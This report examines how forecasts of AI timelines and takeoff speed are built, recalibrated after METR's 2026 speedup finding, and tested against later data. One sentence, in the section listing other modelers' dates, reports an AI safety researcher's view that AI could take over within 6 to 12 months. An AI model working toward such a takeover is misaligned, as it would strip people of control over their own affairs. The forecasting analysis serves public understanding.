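Past growth can't be used to estimate maximum efficiency if that maximum is still far away. Suppose growth slows in proportion to the share of maximum efficiency that researchers have reached. At 1% of the maximum, growth is 1% slower than it would be with no limit. Estimates of the growth rate range from about 2x to 20x a year, so a difference that small would be undetectable.

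The ceiling mostly affects how far a takeoff goes and has little effect on how long it lasts. In the earlier case, each doubling of efficiency takes 23% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and the ceiling is 1,000 times today's efficiency, software reaches it after ten doublings, in about two years. Raising the ceiling to a million times today's efficiency allows ten more doublings, which add less than two months.

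Parts of the research process can reach their limits much earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so further work can at most double it. Similarly, if two necessary steps each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, making that step 1,000 times cheaper only about halves the total. Progress might therefore come in spurts, each ending when AI has exhausted the gains it can easily find. Labs could check for this by recording which kinds of improvement AI is speeding up, how close each is to a theoretical limit, and whether the yearly gains are shrinking.

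### Delays that extra workers can't shorten

The research equation predicts that unlimited researchers would make unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They mention the economist Philip Trammell's version of the equation, in which the current quality of software limits how much progress extra input can produce. This version gives more sensible results but is even harder to estimate.

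Suppose a typical improvement takes ten weeks, eight of human work and two of waiting for experiments. AI labor that is 100 times as fast cuts the total to just over two weeks, a 4.8x speedup. Further gains have to come from shorter experiments. Eth and Davidson expect that experiments and training runs could also become progressively faster. If software efficiency doubles and the lab uses the gain to halve its waiting time, the maximum speedup also doubles. If it tests larger models instead, the wait stays the same.

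The historical record is nearly useless for estimating how much of the time behind each AI improvement is spent waiting, because human work took long enough to hide most of it. Halstead's six-month minimum for some of his simulated takeoffs is therefore a guess. A lab could get a better estimate by recording, for each improvement it adopts, how long people or AIs worked on it and how long they waited. If the waiting time barely falls as AI takes over the work, a takeoff of a few months becomes much less likely.

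### What the speedup of 2026 adds

In December 2025, Kokotajlo doubted that the next year would bring much evidence about takeoff speeds, and thought that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 was more informative than he expected. It implies an AI-driven speedup of 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model distribution from Lifland and colleagues had given a speedup that large a probability under 4%.

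Some parameter in the model was wrong, but one measurement can't show which. If software progress is proportional to labor^0.7, a 1.7x speedup takes 2.1 times the labor. If it is proportional to labor^0.3, the same speedup takes 5.9 times the labor. Both exponents fit the observed speedup, but with 100 times the labor, software progress would be 25 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7 and only 4 times as fast with 0.3. An independent measurement of labor uplift would help distinguish them, which is one reason the quality of uplift studies matters.

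Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x figure. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. This agrees with P-Zero's preliminary result, but it is inferred from the model, and the group reached no strong conclusion about where the model had gone wrong. When they also required a 1.2x speedup in May, progress after November was slower, because the speedup had grown more slowly in these runs than in most of the others that matched 1.7x.

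If automated coding arrives earlier, that may be weak evidence for a fast takeoff. Among the December 2025 simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% had doublings that sped up more sharply than in *AI 2027*, compared with 17% of all runs. But that correlation comes partly from the modelers' assumptions, and Kokotajlo doubts it. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because labs would have accumulated many more chips by then.

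*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a test that doesn't require separate estimates of taste and substitution. It combines the percentage by which one extra ECI point raises research effort, the number of ECI points that better algorithms add, and r. If r is 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration when each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. The paper estimates that each point raises it by 9%, by spreading the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

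The 9% is probably too high, since staff tend to overstate their uplift and labor is only part of research effort. But according to the paper, the figure should rise as AI becomes more useful for research, and the threshold is at least as uncertain as r. The threshold falls to 8% if r is 1.89, the paper-based estimate for language models, and rises to 19% if r is 0.83, the estimate for chess. It also depends on the assumption that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 ECI points. At 10 points, which is closer to what Ho and colleagues measured for Llama models, the threshold is 23% with r at 1. Labs could update the 9% with every release by measuring how much more research the same team completes with the new model than with the old one, on the same chips.

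## How recalibration has moved the forecast dates

A forecast date can move because new evidence comes in, the modelers change their equations, or a forecaster changes a guess. The AI Futures Project has published four revisions since December 2025, and most of them had more than one of these causes. The table shows the forecasters' medians after they adjusted the model's output.

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
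|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | early or mid-2032 | no forecast yet |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | no forecast yet |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's December median is mid-2032 in the project's December post and early 2032 in its April post.

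The last revision, between August and November, moved Lifland's median for an Automated Coder (AC) at least two years earlier, which is more than it first appears. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also qualify as an AC, so anyone who thinks SAR is likely by the end of 2027 must think the same of AC.

### December 2025: a new model and later dates

In December the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind *AI 2027* and reported that its forecast for full coding automation had moved 3 to 5 years later. It compared the two models using Lifland's parameters and the older superhuman coder milestone. With median parameters, the old model gives January 2027 if time horizons grow faster than exponentially and September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The new model gives December 2031, which is about 5 years after the first date and about 3 years after the second, so the reported range is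 not a margin of error.

The project broke down the larger difference:

| Change | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year | data and judgment |
| Less speedup from AI before the milestone | 2 years | the model |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | 1 year | projections |
| Experiment compute added as a research input | 1 year | the model |

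New measurements showed that the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old parameters implied, but this accounts for only about 0.6 of the five years.

The two-year item has two parts. The old model assumed that a constant 2x uplift would permanently double the growth of software efficiency, although faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before reaching the superhuman coder level. For example, if a superhuman coder would speed up software research 16-fold, the old model assumed a 4-fold (√16) speedup from AI halfway to that level, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. The new model's speedup at that point is much smaller. A bug caused about half of the difference in these intermediate values, and an optimistic choice of formula caused the rest.

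Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's. The old model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he distrusted it and put the date in 2030. The new model gave late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Comparing the old model's output with his new personal median would therefore mix the change in the model with the extra time he adds to its output.

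### April 2026: new data and one lower threshold

The April revision reversed much of the delay. The AI Futures Project listed no changes to the model's equations, but it switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened its estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required for AC from three years to one. The forecasters' medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) moved earlier by about a year and a half.

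A modeler can see how much of such a shift comes from data by rerunning the forecast with one input changed at a time. The table shows the results for Kokotajlo's two main changes, assuming simple exponential growth from a horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Three-year threshold | One-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | October 2031 | January 2031 |
| 4 months | March 2030 | September 2029 |

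Changing the doubling time and the threshold together moves AC about 25 months earlier. If the modeler changes the doubling time first, it accounts for 18.5 months and the threshold for 6.3. In the other order, the doubling time accounts for 16.1 months and the threshold for 8.7. The order matters because a lower threshold leaves fewer doublings for the faster rate to shorten. Either way, the doubling time, which is estimated mostly from data, accounts for 65% to 75% of the shift. A modeler should report both orders or their average, since choosing one makes the split look more exact than it is.

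The same method works for changes to the model. A modeler can run the old model on the new data and the new model on the old data, then compare both results with the original forecast. The first step is to reproduce the original date, because a modeler who can't do that will attribute the effect of some forgotten setting to the new evidence.

Changing one input alone sometimes makes little sense. In December, Kokotajlo replaced faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons with exponential growth and kept everything else fixed, which moved the AC date five years later, to 2034. Exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030. But he doubted that he should have kept the threshold fixed, because changing his view of how horizons grow also changed what he thought a given horizon meant.

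### August 2026: three anchors that agree

In August the AI Futures Project began using coding uplift and revenue, as well as time horizon, as anchors for AC. Kokotajlo's median date moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about six. The project described this as a slight change and said it felt somewhat more confident, partly because the three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied.

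The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Each anchor determines only how much capability AC requires. The same projections of compute and staff, and the same model of how AI helps with research, then turn each requirement into a date. The uplift and revenue anchors also rely heavily on data from Anthropic.

The same people also chose the parameters for all three. The project acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Such bias could affect whether the anchors agree, because nobody can measure how much faster each doubling of the time horizon will be than the last. In the simple versions of two anchors, with Kokotajlo's values, uplift puts AC in May 2028, while exponential growth in time horizons puts it in September 2029. If each doubling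 takes 10% less time than the last, the second date also becomes May 2028.

How much the average of several estimates gains in precision depends on how much their errors have in common. If three estimates each have a standard error of two years, their average has a standard error of

2 × √((1 + 2ρ) ÷ 3) years

where ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors. With independent errors (ρ = 0), this is 1.2 years. With ρ at 0.8, it is 1.9 years, hardly better than a single estimate.

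The forecasters' ranges remained wide. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

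### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

The project made its no-slowdown assumption explicit only in August. Until then, its documentation implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Part of the difference between the April and August medians may therefore come from forecasters answering a slightly different question.

Assuming that nobody slows AI down can make a large difference to a forecast. Suppose Halstead's August forecast is right if there is no slowdown, but there is a 20% chance of one that delays AC until after 2035. The overall chance of AC by any given date up to 2035 is then 0.8 times his figure, so it reaches 50% when his figure reaches 62.5%. Interpolating between his 60% and 80% dates puts that in mid-2030, about a year and a half after his median. Anyone planning with these forecasts has to adjust them for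 the chance of a slowdown.

### November 2026: keeping the runs that fit

Lifland and colleagues published their next revision on November 10, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They warned that working quickly might have led to modeling errors, but thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

They had a model whose parameters no longer seemed right and no time to re-estimate them, so they filtered its simulations:

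1. Draw parameter values from the existing distributions and run the model, as before.
2. Check how much AI speeds up overall progress in each run in November 2026.
3. Keep only the runs that match the 1.7x they inferred from METR's report.
4. Take the distribution of SAR dates from those runs.

This is a simple form of Bayesian updating. Parameter values that often produce a 1.7x speedup become more common among the remaining runs, and values that never produce it disappear. Even under Kokotajlo's distribution, the probability of such a speedup was below 4%, so the filter discards more than 96% of runs.

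Lifland and colleagues compared the result with several simpler methods:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs matching 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
| Labor uplift reported by staff | mid-2028 |

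The research-taste extrapolation assumes no further acceleration, and its date depends on whether the calculation includes parameter uncertainty. The uplift-per-point method gives December if the self-reported uplift is accurate and July if AI did no meaningful research a year earlier. Davidson's model gives a date only if software improvements alone can sustain an acceleration.

The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes further automation and its AIs usually start with better research taste. Also requiring a 1.2x speedup in May moves the date later. The forecasters concluded only that SAR would probably arrive sometime in 2027, and none of them adopted February as a prediction.

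凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the capability score METR tracked at Anthropic went from rising about 15 points a year to rising about 29. At the new rate, a milestone 30 points away would take about one year instead of two, so the faster pace would make the forecast dates earlier even without further acceleration.

### Two weaknesses of the filter

Matching a single value treats the 1.7x as exact, but METR would not have been surprised by overall progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate. A modeler can instead weight each run by how well it fits the evidence. The numbers below are invented.

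| Speedup in the run | Share of runs before | Relative likelihood of the evidence | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 60% | 0.02 | 7% |
| 1.3x | 27% | 0.2 | 33% |
| 1.5x | 10% | 0.7 | 42% |
| 1.7x | 3% | 1 | 18% |

The exact filter keeps only the bottom row. With weighting, the median speedup is 1.5x, because 1.7x had such a low starting probability in the model that a slightly worse fit with a much higher starting probability outweighs it. Weighting would probably also move SAR later than February 2027.

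The filter also assumes that the model's equations are right and only its parameters were off. Because it only selects among the model's own runs, it cannot show how much an observation should raise the probability of a different model. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% sure of the equations, under which the observation had a 4% chance, and had given the other 10% to an alternative under which it had a 30% chance. The joint probabilities are 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for the model and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the alternative, so the alternative's probability rises from 10% to about 45%.

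Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in both the equations and the parameters, but called the analysis highly preliminary. The first of the leading explanations they list concerns coding ability close to the AC level. The model has a parameter for how coding tasks vary in difficulty, which controls whether AI takes over coding gradually or mostly at the end. If its value is wrong, the model could underestimate how much AI helps in the last year or two before AC.

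The December revision may have contributed to the miss. Its largest change lowered the estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated, and METR then found that help to be unexpectedly large. The project's November rerun of the older, more optimistic *AI 2027* trend reached a 1.7x speedup in April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implies. The revision's correction for diminishing returns is still sound, but its intermediate speedups now look too small.

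The miss also weakens the case for adding time to a model's output, as Lifland has done, to allow for unknown errors, because such errors can move a date in either direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected too little.

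### Critics of the November revision

Tadepalli mainly disagrees with METR about how much of the acceleration came from extra compute for experiments. By Greenblatt's rule, doubling that compute relative to its trend speeds up overall progress 1.24x with no help from AI. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) also rejects the 7x labor uplift he had earlier used to explain METR's result. He now thinks it is implausible because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experiment compute, or 98% of its researchers, than lose its best AI.

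OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Greenblatt's rule converts the answer into labor uplift:

- with 70% of the compute, software progress runs at 0.7^0.45, or 0.85 times its normal speed
- better AI that exactly makes up for this must speed up software progress 1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.17x
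- the labor uplift is 1.17^(1/0.55), or about 1.3x

That speeds up overall progress by only about 1.1x. The question leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but this matters less because METR's earlier rate runs to October 2025 and so includes the help AI gave at that time. A bigger problem is that the answers come from OpenAI, whereas METR studied Anthropic.

Together, a 1.3x labor uplift and a doubling of experiment compute give an overall speedup of only 1.4x. That matches METR's result for models from all developers, but is well below the 1.9x for Anthropic alone. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher than the survey implies. If the 1.9x is right, the uplift must be much higher, or experiment compute must have grown even faster.

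His objection to the TED-AI forecast is stronger. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but METR measured only progress in AI development. People who expect a long delay between SAR and TED-AI usually attribute it to something else, such as collecting data in other fields, so METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds.

He also argues that if better internal AI were decisive, Google DeepMind could not have caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. Its catching up is weak evidence, because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier and we can't tell from the public models how far apart the internal ones are.

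The short task horizons that Naam found on real research inside OpenAI and Google are another reason to doubt that AI caused most of the speedup, even though METR's 1.9x doesn't depend on time horizons.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts the shift to earlier dates but updated only moderately on whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research. A speedup of about 2x without a severe shortage of compute contradicts the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. He also argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speedup should conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought. That doesn't follow if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, because then research effort grew faster and its returns could be unchanged.

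### Dates from other modelers

| Source | Milestone | Date or probability | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE, median parameters | AI that can do almost everything | 2034 | 2025 |
| Kwa's simpler model | 99% automation of AI research | about 2032 | early 2026 |
| Greenblatt | AC | median around 2030 | spring 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | a little under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | superintelligence | by 2030 | November 2026 |

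Epoch AI's GATE model gives a date of 2034 with its median parameters, according to the AI Futures Project. This date is not a forecast by Epoch AI's staff. Davidson's 2023 model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated inputs.

Greenblatt's forecasts show how quickly such dates become outdated. In late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave a 6% chance that AI would be able to automate AI research and most remote white-collar work by early 2027, though he thought it more likely than not within ten years. His main reason for the low probability was that the trend in time horizons pointed to only about 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026. METR's November results put recent models at about a work week, although on different tasks. His spring median for AC also predates METR's assessment, which by his own rule implies a labor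 uplift of 1.7x to 3.7x. That is above his estimate at the time, so he has probably moved the date since.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the AI Futures Project moved in the right direction but a little too far. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who argued for a slow takeoff in an influential early essay, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls the extrapolation naive.

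Every forecast in the table made before November gives a date of 2030 or later. The gap between these forecasts and the newer ones may come from METR's evidence as much as from different assumptions about how takeoff works. Someone would have to rerun GATE with inputs from late 2026, as Crox did with Davidson's model, to find out how much of its difference from the newer forecasts comes from its assumptions about takeoff.

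## Testing a recalibrated model

A recalibrated model matches the data it was fitted to, so the match is no evidence that its forecasts are right. The filtered AI Futures Model had to reproduce the 1.7x speedup of November 2026 because Lifland and colleagues had discarded every run that didn't. Better evidence comes from changing the data, building a simpler model, scoring early predictions, and withholding some data from the fit.

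### Does the output respond to the data?

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that the timelines model behind *AI 2027* barely responded to one of its main inputs, the starting time horizon. The model started with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extended it until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. It gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* confirms that on this curve the horizon becomes infinite on a date that doesn't depend on where it starts. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, this happens after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

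The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach one working year, before counting any help from AI in research.

| Starting horizon | Each doubling 10% quicker | Every doubling takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 34 months | 58 months |
| 15 seconds | 39 months | 85 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45 months | 220 months |

Starting 60 billion times lower delays the milestone by only 11 months on the accelerating curve.

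The project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get quicker as AI becomes more capable, not as time passes. With a starting horizon of 15 seconds, the first doubling would then take 8.4 months, and the horizon would take 72 months instead of 39 to reach a working year.

That is a fair defense of the curve, but a recalibrated model's result still depends heavily on how much less time each doubling takes than the last, which nobody can measure. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months instead of 45. Lifland later tried to estimate the figure from his own experience of coding projects. He got 7% by comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks, and 30% by comparing weeks with years. The December 2025 model uses a median of 8%.

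titotal also ran the old model backwards, which exposed a bug. In earlier years the model's speedup from AI fell below 1, although its definition compares research with and without AI. It was the same bug that had inflated the old model's intermediate speedups. Lifland had meant to average only AI's contribution, the speedup minus one, which gives 1.9x instead of 3.1x halfway to a superhuman coder.

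Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The project paid each critic $500. Its replacement model starts every simulation in 2012, so a modeler can compare each run with what has happened since then.

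### Does a simpler model agree?

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a model with eight, built on two equations:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × ln(C × S ÷ E))

The first is a version of Jones's research equation, with human labor L and compute C as separate inputs. S is software efficiency, and S′ is how fast it rises. AI can do a share f of AI research tasks, and people work only on the rest, so automating half of the tasks doubles the labor on each of the others. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labor and compute help, and β has the same role as before. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises beyond that.

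| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| α as a share of that sum | 12% to 35% |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labor | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slower |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032. A hand calculation with the middle values of f and 1/v gives September 2031, because effective compute must grow by 6.3 orders of magnitude, which takes 5.7 years at 5 × 2.6 = 13x a year. The simulation gives a later date because compute growth slows and ideas get harder to find. Changing only 1/v in the hand calculation moves the date to the end of 2028 or to May 2034.

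The model leaves out research taste, feedback from the wider economy, and time horizons that grow faster than exponentially. Automation approaches but never reaches 100%, and extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Most of these choices make the predicted date later, but letting labor replace compute more easily than in the AI Futures Model makes it earlier. Kwa doesn't use the model to predict what happens after AI research is automated, since superhuman research taste could make progress much faster then.

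The 2032 date was close to Lifland's median at the time for the Automated Coder (AC). But Kwa took his guesses partly from other timelines models, so the agreement mainly shows that the AI Futures Model's date didn't depend on the model's complexity.

The November evidence is harder for Kwa's model to match. With middle parameter values, his equations give an AI boost to research of about 1.2x in November 2026, well below the 1.7x that METR's later assessment implies. Even with the highest labor exponent in his range, 0.35, a 1.7x boost requires 4.6 times the labor, which means AI already does 78% of the tasks. Reaching 99% from there takes another 3.7 years if effective compute grows 13x a year, or 2.2 years if it grows 1.7 times as fast in orders of magnitude. The faster growth puts 99% automation in early 2029, or in January 2028 with the fastest automation Kwa allows. A forecast of full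 automation in 2027 therefore relies on something his model leaves out, most likely improving research taste.

### Do intermediate predictions come true?

*AI 2027* made predictions for the months before its main milestones, so its authors could grade it early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each metric, the ratio of actual to predicted speed. If a metric takes ten months to reach the level that it reached in six and a half in the scenario, its pace is 65%. Using data up to the end of 2025, they found an overall pace of roughly 65%.

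Two of the paces in the table, for valuation and for AI's speedup of software research, came up in a later exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts.

| Metric | Predicted | Actual | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, against the model's own runs | rising path | slightly faster | 104% |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | steeper path | slower | 66% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18B | about $20B | above 100% |
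| Leading company's valuation | $500B in June 2025 | $500B in October 2025 | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | far behind |
| AI's speedup of software research | not given here | rough estimate | 17% |

The time horizon has two scores because a coding error made the curve on the published graph too steep in 2025. A forecaster who wants a clear grade should publish the predicted values as numbers.

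The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% over individual predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. Suppose those seven each scored 100%, and the other eight were split evenly among four categories and each scored 50%. The average would be 73% over predictions and 60% over categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories because they are less uncertain about compute than about what a given amount of compute can do.

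The choice has a large effect on the dates. The scenario's takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At a pace of 84%, it would begin in May 2027, at 65% in December 2027, and at 58% in April 2028.

Second Thoughts objected that the overall score hides the most important failure. A takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the metric for that speedup had a pace of only 17%, while benchmark scores and data center construction raised the average. Kokotajlo replied that the 17% mostly reflects a revised starting point, since he and his colleagues had overestimated the speedup in early 2025.

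In an invented example, a forecaster thinks the speedup is 1.25x and predicts it will reach 1.85x, a gain of 0.6. It turns out to be 1.35x, so the gain is 0.1, or 17% of the predicted pace. If the true starting value was 1.05x, the gain was 0.3, or 50% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo is right that growth was closer to the prediction than 17% suggests, but the level was still below the prediction, and an average hides the fact that the metric closest to takeoff did worst.

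In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics it used and how it averaged them. It had also changed its method by dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and by grading the speedup from public and internal AI separately. These changes may account for some of the rise from 65%. The largest miss was on a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, and the project wondered whether it had picked a bad measure.

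By November, METR's assessment implied that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. This isn't exactly the quantity graded in February, but a change from far behind to ahead in nine months suggests that nobody can yet estimate AI's contribution well enough to grade a forecast on it.

### Could the model have predicted withheld data?

Fitting a model only to older data and scoring it on newer data guards against choosing equations because they give the known answer. Kwa doubts that anyone can test his whole model this way, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. But a modeler can test its input trends this way.

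METR's time horizon is a good candidate for this test. By early 2025, its data suggested two growth rates, a doubling every seven months over the long run and every four months since 2024. The four-month rate had a slight advantage because its estimate included the first models of 2025. Both projections below start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, just after the cutoff, so they test the growth rate and not the level. The April 2026 result comes from Todd.

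| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 minutes | 39 minutes | 26 minutes |
| February 2026 | 49 minutes | 120 minutes | about 70 minutes |
| April 2026 | 60 minutes | 170 minutes | about 180 minutes |

Errors should be measured in doublings, since a 30-minute error matters much more when the actual value is 15 minutes than when it is three hours. The slower trend misses by an average of 0.7 doublings and the faster one by 0.5. The slower trend was exactly right in August 2025, so someone scoring the two then would have chosen it, but eight months later the faster one was nearly exact.

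The faster trend's better fit is also uncertain, because METR's switch to Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If the new tasks inflated both 2026 measurements by the same percentage, the slower trend would fit better, with an average miss of 0.4 doublings compared with 0.8 for the faster trend. A proper test would measure every model on the same tasks.

Forecasts registered in advance provide a similar test without any refitting. For 2025, forecasters in one survey expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and it scored 81%, but they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. An author at Planned Obsolescence made the same two kinds of error in predictions from December 2024. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting isn't a reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much.

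In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. A modeler who had lowered all benchmark forecasts after the misses of 2025 would have underestimated this score by even more.

### Common errors and their signs

- Counting one trend twice usually makes the forecast too early. The sign is that the model already matches today's pace with AI's contribution switched off.
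- When a modeler mixes milestones, the date moves although no input has changed. Kwa's 99% automation, for instance, isn't the same target as AC.
- A model fitted to the newest AI system changes a lot when the modeler removes that system. From February 2025 to April 2026 the 80% horizon doubled every 3.9 months, but without the April result the figure is 5.4 months.
- Ranges are too narrow, or in the wrong place, if later data keep falling outside them on the same side. Two of Todd's five formal forecasts missed their ranges, both because he expected progress to be too slow. If these were 80% ranges, at least two misses in five would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so he would need more forecasts to tell.
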